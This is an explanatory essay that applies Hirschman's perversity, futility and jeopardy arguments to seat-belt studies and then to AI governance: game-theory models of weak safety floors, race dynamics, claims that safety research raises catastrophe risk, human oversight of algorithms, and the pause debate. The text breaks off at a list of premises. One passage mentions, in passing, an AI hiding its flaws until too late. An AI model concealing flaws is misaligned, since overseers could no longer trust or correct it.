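# Unintended-consequence arguments against AI interventions: Hirschman's perversity, futility and jeopardy theses

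## Hirschman's three arguments against reform

An unintended-consequence argument is an objection to a policy's results rather than its aim. People who make it agree, or claim to agree, that poverty or road deaths or dangerous machines are bad, but argue that the proposed remedy will go wrong. People have argued this way about most of the large reforms of the last two centuries, and now do so about artificial intelligence (AI). Some opponents of AI regulation warn that a badly drafted safety rule will reduce safety, or that halting AI development will lead to a more dangerous race. Others think that no rule can hold the technology back, or that the rules will harm society more than they protect it. Critics of AI companies use the same reasoning to argue against deploying AI.

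The usual names for these arguments come from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) surveys objections to reform since the French Revolution. Hirschman thought that most of them came down to three: the reform will make the problem worse (perversity), change nothing (futility), or endanger something more valuable (jeopardy).

Hirschman had outlined the book's plan in a lecture, *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), which was a shortened version of its first chapter. The sociologist T. H. Marshall had described the growth of citizenship in the West as orderly, with civil rights arriving in the eighteenth century, the vote in the nineteenth and the welfare state in the twentieth. Hirschman disagreed that it was orderly, because each advance had provoked a counterattack, and he noticed that opponents argued in similar ways each time. He thought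 this was because most people have approved of progress since the Enlightenment, so an opponent of reform gains little by attacking its goal and is safer endorsing the goal, "sincerely or otherwise", and attacking the means.

### Perversity, futility and jeopardy

The perversity thesis is the claim that a measure will worsen the problem its supporters want to solve. Under Hirschman's strict definition, the critic must argue that the reform will move society in the opposite direction from the one the reformers wanted. Saying that it will fall short, cost too much or have unpleasant side effects is not enough. His founding example is Edmund Burke, the British politician and writer, who predicted in 1790 that the French Revolution's promises of equality and rights would end under "an ignoble oligarchy". After Napoleon's fall, the German economist Adam Müller turned Burke's forecast about France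 into a law of history, claiming that people who act without religion cannot break any chain without sinking into deeper slavery.

Economists know perversity best from arguments that welfare increases poverty. In these arguments, relief makes poverty less painful, so some people who could work choose relief instead, and the number of poor people grows. English critics of the Poor Laws (the old system of public relief) reasoned like this for generations, and Charles Murray did so again in *Losing Ground* (1984), an attack on American welfare programmes. In 1834 Parliament acted on the critics' warning and confined relief to workhouses, which separated families and made the inmates wear special clothing so that nobody would enter one by choice. The change led to riots and a protest movement, and Dickens attacked the workhouses in *Oliver Twist*. By Hirschman's account, the argument then stayed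 in disrepute for a long time. The old relief may still have had a perverse effect, but this history shows that a government can do harm by guarding against one.

The futility thesis is the claim that a measure will have no real effect on the problem. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein revisits Hirschman's book, gives the example of opponents of universal suffrage. They argued that the vote was a cosmetic reform that would achieve little or nothing because the basic structures of society would stay the same. Hirschman illustrated the attitude with a joke from Communist eastern Europe that under capitalism man exploits man, and under communism it's the other way round. People who make futility arguments often also suspect the motives behind a measure. Critics of the welfare state reasoned that if a programme did nothing for the poor, somebody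 else must be living off it, and they pointed to the administrators and social workers on its payroll.

The jeopardy thesis is that a measure will endanger something else of value, whether or not it solves the problem. Critics made two such arguments against the welfare state, that a government large enough to provide for everyone might threaten individual liberty and that it might threaten democracy. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that a state with the exclusive power to provide certain services would have to coerce people at its own discretion to provide them. Sunstein notes that slippery-slope arguments also belong here. For example, opponents of a modest gun law say that it will lead to confiscation, though the law may be harmless in itself.

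The jeopardy thesis is the hardest of the three for an audience to judge, because they have to weigh a gain such as less poverty against a loss such as less liberty, with no common unit. Hirschman observed that the argument becomes more persuasive when the endangered thing is an earlier reform. Both sides of the comparison then count as progress, and the audience has to decide whether to risk the old gain for the new one.

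### Measuring a reaction

The perversity and futility arguments conflict, because a critic who expects a reform to backfire must think society reacts strongly to it, while one who expects it to have no effect must think society hardly changes. Hirschman remarked that the two arguments therefore tend to come from different critics. The French Revolution had both kinds. Burke thought it would turn liberty into tyranny, while Alexis de Tocqueville argued in the following century that it had changed rather little, although it seemed epochal. Anyone who uses both arguments against one measure has to apply them to different outcomes or periods, and specify which argument applies to which.

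A simple ratio makes the disagreement easier to see. Call it the offset: the share of a measure's direct benefit that people's reactions cancel.

offset = harms that reactions add ÷ harms that the measure directly prevents

Suppose a safety rule directly prevents 100 injuries a year, and people respond by taking more risks, switching to something the rule does not cover, or evading it.

| Injuries directly prevented | Injuries added by reactions | Net result | Offset | What happened |
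|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 60 fewer | 0.4 | The rule works, less well than planned |
| 100 | 100 | no change | 1 | The rule is futile |
| 100 | 130 | 30 more | 1.3 | The rule backfires |

Here, "backfire" means an actual perverse effect, not the claim that one will occur. An offset between 0 and 1 supports neither the futility thesis nor the perversity thesis. A critic who shows that people will react to a rule has shown at most that the offset is above 0, which is far from showing that it is above 1. Reactions can also help, in which case the offset is below 0 and the measure does more good than its designers expected. The scale does not cover jeopardy, where the loss falls on something other than the measure's goal.

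The ratio also separates two kinds of futility that Hirschman's definition treats as one. A measure may never affect the problem, as critics said of the vote, so there is no direct benefit for people's reactions to cancel. Or it may work as designed, but people's reactions cancel the whole benefit. In the second case people have reacted a great deal even though the total has not changed, so a finding of "no effect" is little evidence of how strongly they reacted. The most famous study in this area reported a result of this second kind.

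### What happened with seat belts

In the late 1960s the US government required new cars to have seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windshield, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Engineering studies implied that without these devices annual road deaths would be about 20 percent higher. In 1975 the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules, compared it with the actual rate and found no reduction in deaths. He argued that drivers who feel safer drive less carefully. The data suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

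Sunstein points out in a footnote that the seat-belt story, which people often cite as a case of perversity, is a case of futility, since Peltzman found an offset of about 1. But a pedestrian might fairly have called the result a backfire and a driver might have called it a success, because the verdict depends on whose deaths are counted.

An offset of almost exactly 1 is suspicious, because people can react to an intervention without their reaction being the same size as its benefit. Complete cancellation would be a coincidence unless some further mechanism held total risk fixed. The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed such a mechanism in 1982, in which people have a target level of risk and adjust their driving until they are back at it.

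Later researchers mostly found a smaller offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behaviour in time-series data, but the engineering effects of the safety devices appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, however, judged the offset large enough to matter, though imprecisely estimated, and expected only a modest net saving from combining rules on restraint systems with looser speed limits. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* reports that most earlier tests had found some offsetting behaviour, but with aggregate data, which cannot track individual drivers.

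The best-known later test concerns a different policy, state laws requiring people to wear the belts already fitted in their cars. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, compiled figures on belt use and road deaths for all fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They distinguished deaths inside cars from deaths outside them, because belts protect occupants but not pedestrians or cyclists. If belts make drivers careless, deaths among people outside cars should rise with belt use.

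People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison of belt use with deaths mixes the effect of belts with the danger that led people to wear them. When Cohen and Einav made that comparison, more belt use went with more occupant deaths. Several earlier researchers had seen the same pattern and taken it as support for Peltzman. When Cohen and Einav instead compared each state with itself over time, more belt use went with fewer deaths. The estimated reduction in deaths nearly doubled when they used only the changes in belt use caused by seat-belt laws. They reasoned that the timing of a law depended mostly on politics and had little to do with that year's accidents.

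With that correction, belt use clearly reduced deaths among occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among non-occupants. Raising national belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save an estimated 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the 5,536 the federal government had been promising.

It would be premature to treat the whole gap as an offset, which would put the offset between 0.46 and 0.73. The government's figure may have been too high, and the study found no detectable increase in deaths outside cars, which careless driving should have caused. But only about 5,000 of the roughly 40,000 people killed each year were outside cars, so a modest increase would be hard to distinguish from noise. The results are therefore consistent with a small offset, but hardly with one near 1.

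Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the result and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer occupant deaths. Laws that police could enforce only after stopping a driver for another reason had weaker effects, which varied with the statistical model. Most of their tests showed no increase in deaths among people outside cars, but a few showed one, notably when they weighted states by population and looked at states that had moved from the weaker kind of law to the stronger.

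In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman called his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He stands by the principle that regulation provokes offsetting behaviour, and says his critics accept it too but dispute the size of the reaction in each case. In 1988, before most of this evidence existed, Hirschman guessed that compulsory belts might make some drivers less vigilant and so cause some accidents, but that total deaths were quite unlikely to rise. He thought the typical outcome was that "some positive margin survives".

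### Unintended does not mean unwelcome

The sociologist Robert Merton asked in 1936 why purposive action so often has results that nobody expected. Mica (2015), in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, lists the sources Merton identified. People may be ignorant of something that matters, especially in complex situations, or they may know enough and misjudge it. They may want the immediate result so badly that they do not look further, or feel so bound by a basic value that they act on it whatever follows. A public prediction can also change the behaviour it describes. These sources explain why forecasts fail, but they do not imply that the unexpected result will be bad, still less that it will be the exact opposite of what people wanted, as the perversity thesis holds.

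Hirschman's main complaint was that critics who always predict the reverse of the intended result assume outcomes are as predictable as reformers think they are. The idea of unintended consequences had entered social thought as a reason for uncertainty. One of its most famous early uses, Adam Smith's invisible hand, was about a benefit, since people pursuing their own interest make a whole country richer. Hirschman suspected that welcome side effects get less attention because nobody has to do anything about them.

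Hirschman added that some policies have few side effects. Unemployment pay may tempt a few people to stay unemployed, but hardly anyone would injure themselves to qualify for a disability pension. How much people can react to a policy depends on how easily they can change the behaviour it concerns. A critic who predicts a large reaction should be able to say what people will do differently.

Hirschman generally expects backfires to be uncommon because governments learn. Policy-making is mostly repetitive and incremental, so officials can notice that a policy is starting to backfire one year and correct it the next. Hirschman himself attached that condition. His argument is therefore less reassuring for measures that are hard to reverse or whose effects take decades to show, because officials don't get a second try.

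### What a catalogue of arguments can prove

Hirschman wanted his survey to establish "some presumption" that the standard reasoning against reform "is frequently faulty", as he wrote in a passage from the last chapter that Sunstein quotes. His reason was that people use the same arguments almost routinely in a wide variety of situations.

This is weaker than a refutation. If ten of a hundred reforms will backfire, a critic who predicts a backfire every time will be right 10% of the time, which anyone could have guessed without her. A critic who warns about those ten and only ten of the rest will be right half the time. Her warnings are more informative, even if the two critics use identical words, because she doesn't issue them for the other eighty reforms. If Hirschman is right that opponents of reform almost always issue such warnings, the warning alone carries hardly any information,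 and a listener has to look at the evidence given for it.

Hirschman collected warnings but did not count outcomes. In the lecture he says that it is not his purpose to discuss the substance of the arguments against welfare policy. The one exception is a Colombian land law of 1936, and a single case is weak evidence for a claim about two centuries. The law was supposed to turn tenants into owners, but most local accounts held that it had led landowners to evict their tenants instead. Hirschman had gone through the record years earlier and concluded that the law had done a fair amount of good.

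Even a full count would be hard to interpret, because a warning that people act on can prevent the disaster it predicts. Jerry Muller discusses such self-defeating prophecies in *A Mertonian Toolkit*. If a perversity warning led the drafters of a law to close a loophole, the warning would look like a false alarm in a catalogue like Hirschman's.

Muller had been an early critic of the book, which he reviewed in *The Public Interest* in 1991 under the title "Albert Hirschman's Rhetoric of Recrimination". The French sociologist Raymond Boudon, who had written his own book on perverse effects, followed with an essay in *Le Débat* in 1992. The objection Hirschman heard most often was that repeating an argument does not make it false, and that labeling it "the perversity thesis" does not answer it. If a minimum wage does put low-paid workers out of work, it does so whether or not somebody made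 a similar argument about the price of bread in 1795.

David Gordon, writing from the free-market side in Mises Review's *Tea for One* (1996), made a sharper version of this criticism of Hirschman. He argued that anyone who accepts a proposal's aim but still opposes it can say little except that it will fail or do damage. The three theses would then cover nearly every objection of that sort, so it would be no surprise to find them everywhere. His argument has considerable force, especially for jeopardy, which is broad enough to include almost any drawback. It is weaker for perversity and futility, because a critic could always say that a reform will do about half the good its supporters expect, which fits neither thesis. Hirschman noticed that people seldom settle for this objection when they could make a more dramatic one.

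Gordon also thought that Hirschman had misread Burke. In Gordon's view, Burke had never wanted the Revolution's goals and believed that it was achieving them. That may be a fair account of what Burke wanted, but he also predicted that the revolutionaries would end up with an oligarchy instead of equality, which is a perversity argument, as Hirschman says.

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction — Two Years Later* (1993), Hirschman conceded the main objection, agreeing that finding one of his three arguments in use "by no means constitutes in and of itself a refutation" (quoted in Mises Review). He also gave examples that help the other side, in which one step forward had blocked the next. Soviet planners built up heavy industry and never got to looking after consumers, while Latin American industrialization got stuck in the opposite direction. These cases are close to what people who argue jeopardy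 have in mind. But Hirschman also described a happier pattern, which he called sailing against the wind. A country gains in growth while losing ground on equality, then does the reverse, and over time ends up ahead on both, so a real conflict between two goals in any one year need not be permanent.

Hirschman offered reformers practical advice in a later essay for The American Prospect. He thought they should study the three arguments, because opponents are good at spotting real defects, but should also know when to stop looking for problems. His example was a plan to collect child support by deducting it from absent fathers' wages. The economist Robert Reischauer circulated a memorandum listing every unintended repercussion that might follow: fathers might press for abortions, take jobs off the books, or move to another state under a new identity. Hirschman thought the list was worth having,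 but being able to imagine a reaction gives little indication of how many people will react that way. Searching for dangers also takes effort, and past some point the effort outweighs the benefit. Nor can anyone foresee the remedies people will devise once problems appear.

### The reformers' own stock arguments

While writing the book, Hirschman noticed that reformers had stock arguments too, similar to the ones he was collecting, and he added an unplanned chapter about them. He had already conceded in the lecture that any group out of power, not only conservatives, will use the perversity and futility arguments against whatever the government is doing. Sunstein mentions that Hirschman nearly called the book *The Rhetoric of Intransigence*, which would have suited its final contents better. Shorten (2015), in *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered*, has since tried to define "reaction" more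 satisfactorily than Hirschman did.

The synergy illusion is the belief that good reforms always support one another and never conflict, the opposite of the jeopardy thesis. Hirschman found it the hardest of the reformers' arguments to give up, since reforms often do reinforce each other and it is reasonable to say so when they do. In The American Prospect, he worried that people who believe it without exception start by thinking that nothing stands in the way of their reform and come to think that nothing should. If an older freedom then turns out to be an obstacle, they are ready to sacrifice it, as the jeopardy thesis predicts.

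Reformers who claim to have history on their side argue that a reform is bound to come, so resisting it is pointless. This argument mirrors the futility thesis. Both treat social change as governed by laws that nobody can alter, and they differ only in which way those laws run. Hirschman thought that after the collapse of the Soviet Union, reformers could give up this argument without losing much.

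The imminent-danger argument is that disaster will follow unless society acts at once, whatever the side effects. Hirschman paired it with the perversity thesis, because a listener who expects catastrophe has no patience for warnings that the remedy could backfire. The reviewer for Chronicles, a conservative magazine, paired it with jeopardy instead. Hirschman considered it the most dispensable of the reformers' arguments and called it a kind of blackmail. For decades Western reformers had promised that their programmes would prevent revolution, and he would have preferred them to defend the programmes as just.

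His critics' reply about perversity applies equally here. The Chronicles reviewer noted that the danger is sometimes real, citing Chiang Kai-shek, who failed to carry out land reform on the Chinese mainland and had to spend the rest of his life on Taiwan. Many people who want strict rules on AI soon are making an imminent-danger argument, but labeling it that way doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

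## How a weak safety rule can lower safety

One of the most precise perversity arguments about AI regulation comes from game theory. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes conditions under which a legal minimum standard leaves an AI product less safe than no standard would. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work in July 2026, and news sites reported that weak regulation is worse than none, but the model supports that claim only under those conditions.

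### A developer, an application company and a regulator

Many AI products pass through two companies. A general-purpose developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, builds a base model for many uses. An application company then adapts it to one use, such as summarizing doctors' notes, and sells the result. The model has four steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, called a floor, for the application company, the developer or both.
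2. The developer invests in safety and brings the base model to level s₀.
3. The application company adds to this and brings the finished product to level s₁. It can also drop out, in which case neither company earns anything.
4. The companies divide the revenue. The developer gets a share d, and the application company gets the rest.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number and customers pay more for a safer product. Each company's payoff is its share of the revenue minus the cost of its own safety work:

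developer's payoff = d × r × s₁ − c₀ × s₀²

application company's payoff = (1 − d) × r × s₁ − c₁ × (s₁ − s₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, while c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for each company. Squaring makes each additional unit of safety cost more than the last. By the paper's definition, a rule backfires if final safety s₁ is lower than it would be with no rule.

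The paper's main example sets r, c₀ and c₁ to 1. Suppose the companies also split revenue equally. Without a rule, the application company adds only 0.25 of safety, because going further would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer faces the same trade-off and also adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875.

Now the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.49 for the application company alone, which the product already exceeds. Without the rule, if the developer invested nothing, the product's safety would be only 0.25 and the developer's payoff 0.125. With the rule, the application company would have to raise safety to 0.49 by itself or leave the market, and it would comply because it would still earn slightly more than zero. The developer therefore invests nothing, which raises its payoff from 0.1875 to 0.245, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

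In the first version of the paper, the companies renegotiate their split once they know the rule. The developer then takes almost 88 percent of the revenue and invests 0.245, but final safety is still 0.49. In both cases, the rule reduces safety by 2 percent and eliminates nearly all of the application company's profit.

### Which floors backfire

A short calculation from the paper's formulas also gives the full range of floors that backfire when the split stays equal. If the developer invests nothing and the application company just meets a floor f, the developer earns f/2. This beats the 0.1875 it earned without a rule whenever f is above 0.375. The application company earns f/2 − f², so it stays in the market if f is at most 0.5. Floors between about 0.375 and 0.5 therefore lower final safety to the floor itself. The largest drop, about a quarter, comes from a floor just above 0.375.

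Floors below 0.375 change nothing. The floors that do backfire require only what the companies were already doing, so they have no direct benefit. The offset, which is the share of a rule's direct benefit that people's reactions cancel, therefore can't describe them.

The range also depends on how the two companies split the revenue. If the developer's share is 20 percent, floors backfire only between 0.45 and 0.5, and safety falls by at most 10 percent. Laufer and colleagues proved that some floor on the application company will backfire whenever both companies get part of the revenue, but that floor may lower safety only slightly.

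In a second version, Laufer and colleagues let the companies invest in performance as well as safety, and showed that a floor can still backfire whenever the market would lead each company to invest in both. If customers pay only for performance and the companies invest nothing in safety, a floor can't backfire, because there is no voluntary safety for it to displace. This exception could matter a great deal, since customers have an obvious reason to pay for a medical tool that makes fewer mistakes, but much less reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers, such as those that stop a model from helping somebody build a weapon.

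### What stricter rules do

The same formulas show what happens under other rules, again with an equal split.

| Developer's floor | Application company's floor | Developer invests | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Application company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| none | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| none | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
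| none | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| none | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| none | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.235 | 0.093 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the application company double final safety, and both companies earn more than they would without a rule. Without one, each company pays the whole cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the resulting revenue, so both stop too early. Both would gain by agreeing to do more, but the application company moves last and would earn more by breaking the agreement, and the developer knows this. A law would hold both companies to the agreement, and Laufer and colleagues think this may help explain why some AI companies openly ask for regulation.

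A floor of 1 on the application company alone also doubles safety in this example. The developer has to contribute 0.29, because otherwise the application company would drop out and the developer would earn nothing. The application company only breaks even, so any cost that the model leaves out could drive it from the market. Putting a rule on the wrong company divides the work unfairly if the rule is strict, but can make the product less safe if the rule is weak.

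Regulating both companies can also backfire. With a floor of 0.1 for the developer and 0.49 for the application company, the developer invests only 0.1 and leaves the rest to the application company. Cutting back remains worthwhile for the developer until its floor reaches about 0.24, almost what it would have invested without regulation. In the model, a floor on the developer alone is the only arrangement that never backfires.

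### From the model to real laws

Laufer explained in a Fast Company Middle East article, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, that a weak floor, in the technical sense, is one at or below the level that the companies would have reached without regulation. In ordinary speech, a weak rule is one that requires little. Laufer also wrote that the model "is not a measure of any existing law".

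Press coverage mostly left out this definition. In Gizmodo's *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, Yildirim (2026) explained that the problem arises when governments regulate application companies and exempt developers, but the headline omits both that condition and the meaning of "weak". PYMNTS's headline, *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* (2026), is more accurate because it includes "can". In the article, however, PYMNTS blamed rules that are "poorly targeted or insufficiently stringent", while in the model safety falls only when a rule is both.

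The difference matters because people also argue about rules that are weak in the ordinary sense. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) wanted an international ban on superintelligent AI until somebody could prove it safe. But he thought light-touch rules might be easier to pass in the meantime, and he considered several ways they could reduce the risk of extinction. A light-touch rule that requires slightly more than companies already do isn't weak in Laufer's sense, and the model gives no reason to oppose it.

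A legislature could easily pass a rule that is weak in Laufer's sense by accident, since one standard may be demanding in one industry and lax in another. The first version of the paper includes an example with one developer and three application companies in different markets, where a single floor on the application companies reduced safety in two of the three. A legislature might also write existing practice into law to avoid a fight with industry. The European Union's AI Act, however, puts duties on both developers and application companies, so it isn't the pure case that the headlines describe. The model can't show whether the Act's duties on developers are high enough.

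The model also makes the doubtful assumption that safety work is interchangeable, so that an application company can put back whatever the developer leaves out. Laufer's article points out that a medical software company can't easily find vulnerabilities it inherited from the base model. If the application company can't make up the shortfall and the regulator notices, nobody can lawfully sell the product, so the developer has a good reason not to cut back on safety work. If the regulator doesn't notice, the product goes on sale and is less safe than the model predicts.

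The main results also assume one developer and one application company. With several developers, an application company facing a safety floor could switch to a rival developer whose base model needed less work, and developers might then compete on safety. Laufer and colleagues left competition to future research. They also considered testing every regulatory option empirically to be prohibitive, so the argument has a clear mechanism and conditions but no measured case. Supporting evidence would be a developer that cut its own audits or testing after a law made its customers responsible for them.

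### Spending safety on speed

A developer can also keep up its safety work and use the added safety to go faster, as Peltzman thought drivers did with seat belts. Robert Trager and four co-authors modelled this possibility in a 2022 working paper, and GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets readers explore the model. In the scenario, researchers find a fairly cheap way to align many, but not all, AI systems and tell every relevant company and government. The question is whether this makes AI systems safer, given that companies can respond by taking risks they would previously have avoided.

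A calculation separate from their model shows how research could backfire even for a developer with no rivals. Suppose the developer has a business worth 1 and can gain an extra v by going faster, but with a chance k × v of a disaster that destroys everything it has. Its expected payoff is then (1 + v) × (1 − k × v).

If k is 0.8, the developer does best by choosing a speed of v = 0.125, and the chance of disaster is 10 percent. If safety research then halves k to 0.4, the chance of disaster at the old speed would fall to 5 percent. But the developer had been cautious only because speed was so dangerous, and it now does best by choosing v = 0.75, which raises the chance of disaster to 30 percent.

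The result depends on how much faster the developer can go. If a shortage of chips or engineers keeps v from rising above 0.2, the chance of disaster falls to 8 percent, and the research has helped, though less than it might have. These numbers are invented, but anyone making this argument about a real company would need to estimate the same quantities.

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh found a related pattern with two competing firms. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the firms race forever when risk is low but cannot do so when it is high. Research that somewhat reduced the risk could therefore, in principle, make an endless race possible.

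Competition gives developers another reason to choose speed. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman argued that if being first is valuable enough, each team has an incentive to neglect safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager reviewed later models in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), in which the risk also depends on what the teams know about capabilities and how far ahead the leader is. In their own model, developers divide their spending between safety, which determines the probability of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. They found that subsidizing the more safety-conscious developers doesn't reliably improve safety unless those developers are much more safety-conscious than their rivals. Presumably this is because a subsidy also helps a developer compete, and rivals respond.

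Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn also reached mixed conclusions when they modeled a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. In their model, described by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), each firm shifts resources from safety to speed as more firms join the race. Firms may keep racing when they expect the technology to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part.

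In these models, restricting computing power can reduce safety when there are only a few firms, since a firm with more resources may spend some of the extra on safety. But if one firm credibly commits to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Critics who say that one company's caution only helps the others win are assuming that its rivals won't slow down. The models don't support a general presumption that safety measures backfire in a race, or that they work.

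There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants could choose safe or unsafe development. The experiment tested whether their choices depended mainly on the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their position in the race. Falling behind drove the unsafe choices. Managers of an AI company may behave differently from players in a game, but the result is a reason to worry about any measure that slows down only some competitors. The same concern comes up in the debate about pausing AI.

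### Safety research that only cautious laboratories use

Some people who worry about AI apply the perversity argument to safety research itself. An early version appears in *When is AI safety research harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Research that makes AI do what people want also makes it more useful, and companies are more likely to deploy useful systems. If safety is very hard, some systems that seem safe when companies release them won't be. The post also gives the main reply, which is that every bit of safety research helps if failures come in degrees rather than being either harmless or total.

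A more recent post, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, concentrates on who adopts the research. "P(doom)" is informal shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. The argument has four premises:

1. Laboratories with more capable AI improve it faster than laboratories with less capable AI.
2. Cautious laboratories develop AI more slowly than reckless ones.
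3. Reckless laboratories are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious laboratories will adopt more of the safety standards that outside researchers propose than reckless ones will.

On this view, each new precaution that safety researchers find slows the cautious laboratories and lets the reckless ones pull ahead. That lead grows because it attracts investors and because the leaders' better models help build the next ones. With less safety research, the cautious laboratories would stay close enough for a lucky breakthrough to put them in front. Strong policy combined with strong research would hold every laboratory to the same standards. The post therefore recommends spending more on advocacy, ideally without cutting research.

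The first premise is plausible, because investors like to back leaders and AI can help with AI research. But the author also concedes that the top laboratories have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. If caution set a laboratory back a lot and small leads grew quickly, the gap in capabilities would probably be bigger. The author replies that nobody should count on the present situation lasting. That may be right, but the similarity in capabilities is still some evidence against the first two premises taken together.

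The author considers the second premise the weakest. Safety tests take computing power, a failed test can mean retraining a model, and a cautious company may turn down profitable work. The author cites Anthropic, which the US government designated a supply-chain risk, keeping federal contractors from using its products. But caution can also attract customers who worry about leaked data, and a reckless company may have an accident that sets it back further than any test would have. The author answers that a dangerous AI might hide its flaws until it was too late for anyone to learn from a setback, and that the safety businesses pay for may have little to do with preventing extinction.

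The third premise is hard to dispute, since "reckless" here largely means more likely to cause a disaster. The fourth premise is probably true as well, but it isn't enough to establish the conclusion, because safety research also makes a cautious laboratory safer. That benefit must be weighed against any increase in the chance that a reckless laboratory will lead.

Suppose that without the research, a cautious laboratory has a 50 percent chance of leading the race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if it leads and 20 percent if a reckless laboratory leads, so the overall risk is 15 percent. Now suppose the research halves the cautious laboratory's risk to 5 percent and leaves the reckless one's unchanged. The overall risk rises only if the cautious laboratory's chance of leading falls below a third. If the reckless laboratory also adopts a few easy precautions that lower its risk to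 18 percent, the cautious laboratory's chance of leading would have to fall below about 23 percent.

In this illustration, research does net harm only if it slows the cautious laboratories quite a lot. The post doesn't estimate how much any safety technique slows a laboratory down. It also treats safety research mainly as a source of extra tests, although it acknowledges that some of this research makes testing easier. The argument works best against burdensome precautions that only a conscientious company would take, and is much weaker against easy ones that any company might want.

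Trager's group drew a milder conclusion from its model. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* says safety research is plausibly extremely important but may not be enough by itself, so people also have to consider how companies use it and how governments oversee it. This is an argument for doing both, much like the argument for setting safety floors for both developers and application companies.

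### Human oversight and false assurance

A safety rule can also do harm by making people trust something they would otherwise have rejected. Ben Green made this argument about government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Many governments allow agencies to use algorithms in decisions about people's lives if a human oversees the result. Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that most people can't provide the oversight they require. Reviewers tend to defer to an algorithm when it is wrong, and when they overrule it they often make the decision worse. The promise of oversight also encourages agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the human overseers.

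Suppose an agency's staff decide 1,000 benefit claims a year and get 80 of them wrong. A vendor offers an algorithm that would get 120 wrong, so the agency would normally turn it down. Then the government introduces a rule that a human must review every decision. The agency expects its reviewers to catch half the mistakes, which would leave 60, and buys the algorithm. The reviewers catch only 20. The agency now makes 100 mistakes a year, and claimants are worse off than before the rule.

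But if the agency was going to buy the algorithm anyway, the same reviewers have reduced the number of mistakes from 120 to 100. The rule backfires only if it changes the agency's decision to buy. So besides showing that people are bad at oversight, the critic has to show that the promise of oversight leads agencies to adopt algorithms they would otherwise have refused. Green's remedy addresses both points. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice publicly and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works.

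A similar worry applies to the industry as a whole. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), members of the AI Now Institute, warned that a federal law requiring companies to disclose some information, while stopping American states from demanding more, would make the industry look properly regulated but let it carry on as before. The article's subtitle, "Weak Regulation is as Bad as None", resembles the Gizmodo headline, but its argument does not involve developers shifting safety work to their customers. It is closer to a futility argument, with the added complaint that the law would block stricter ones. How much harm the law did would depend on which rules the states would otherwise have passed and enforced.

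## The argument that pausing AI would make it more dangerous

In 2023 thousands of scientists, business leaders and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. The term "pause" covers any such halt, whether companies choose it or a law requires it. Later that year Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI. Scott Alexander summarized it in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, noting that the participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause was possible or would do any good.

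The fullest perversity argument came from the AI researcher Nora Belrose. Her essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argues that the kind of pause governments might really adopt would raise the risk of catastrophe. It has four main premises:

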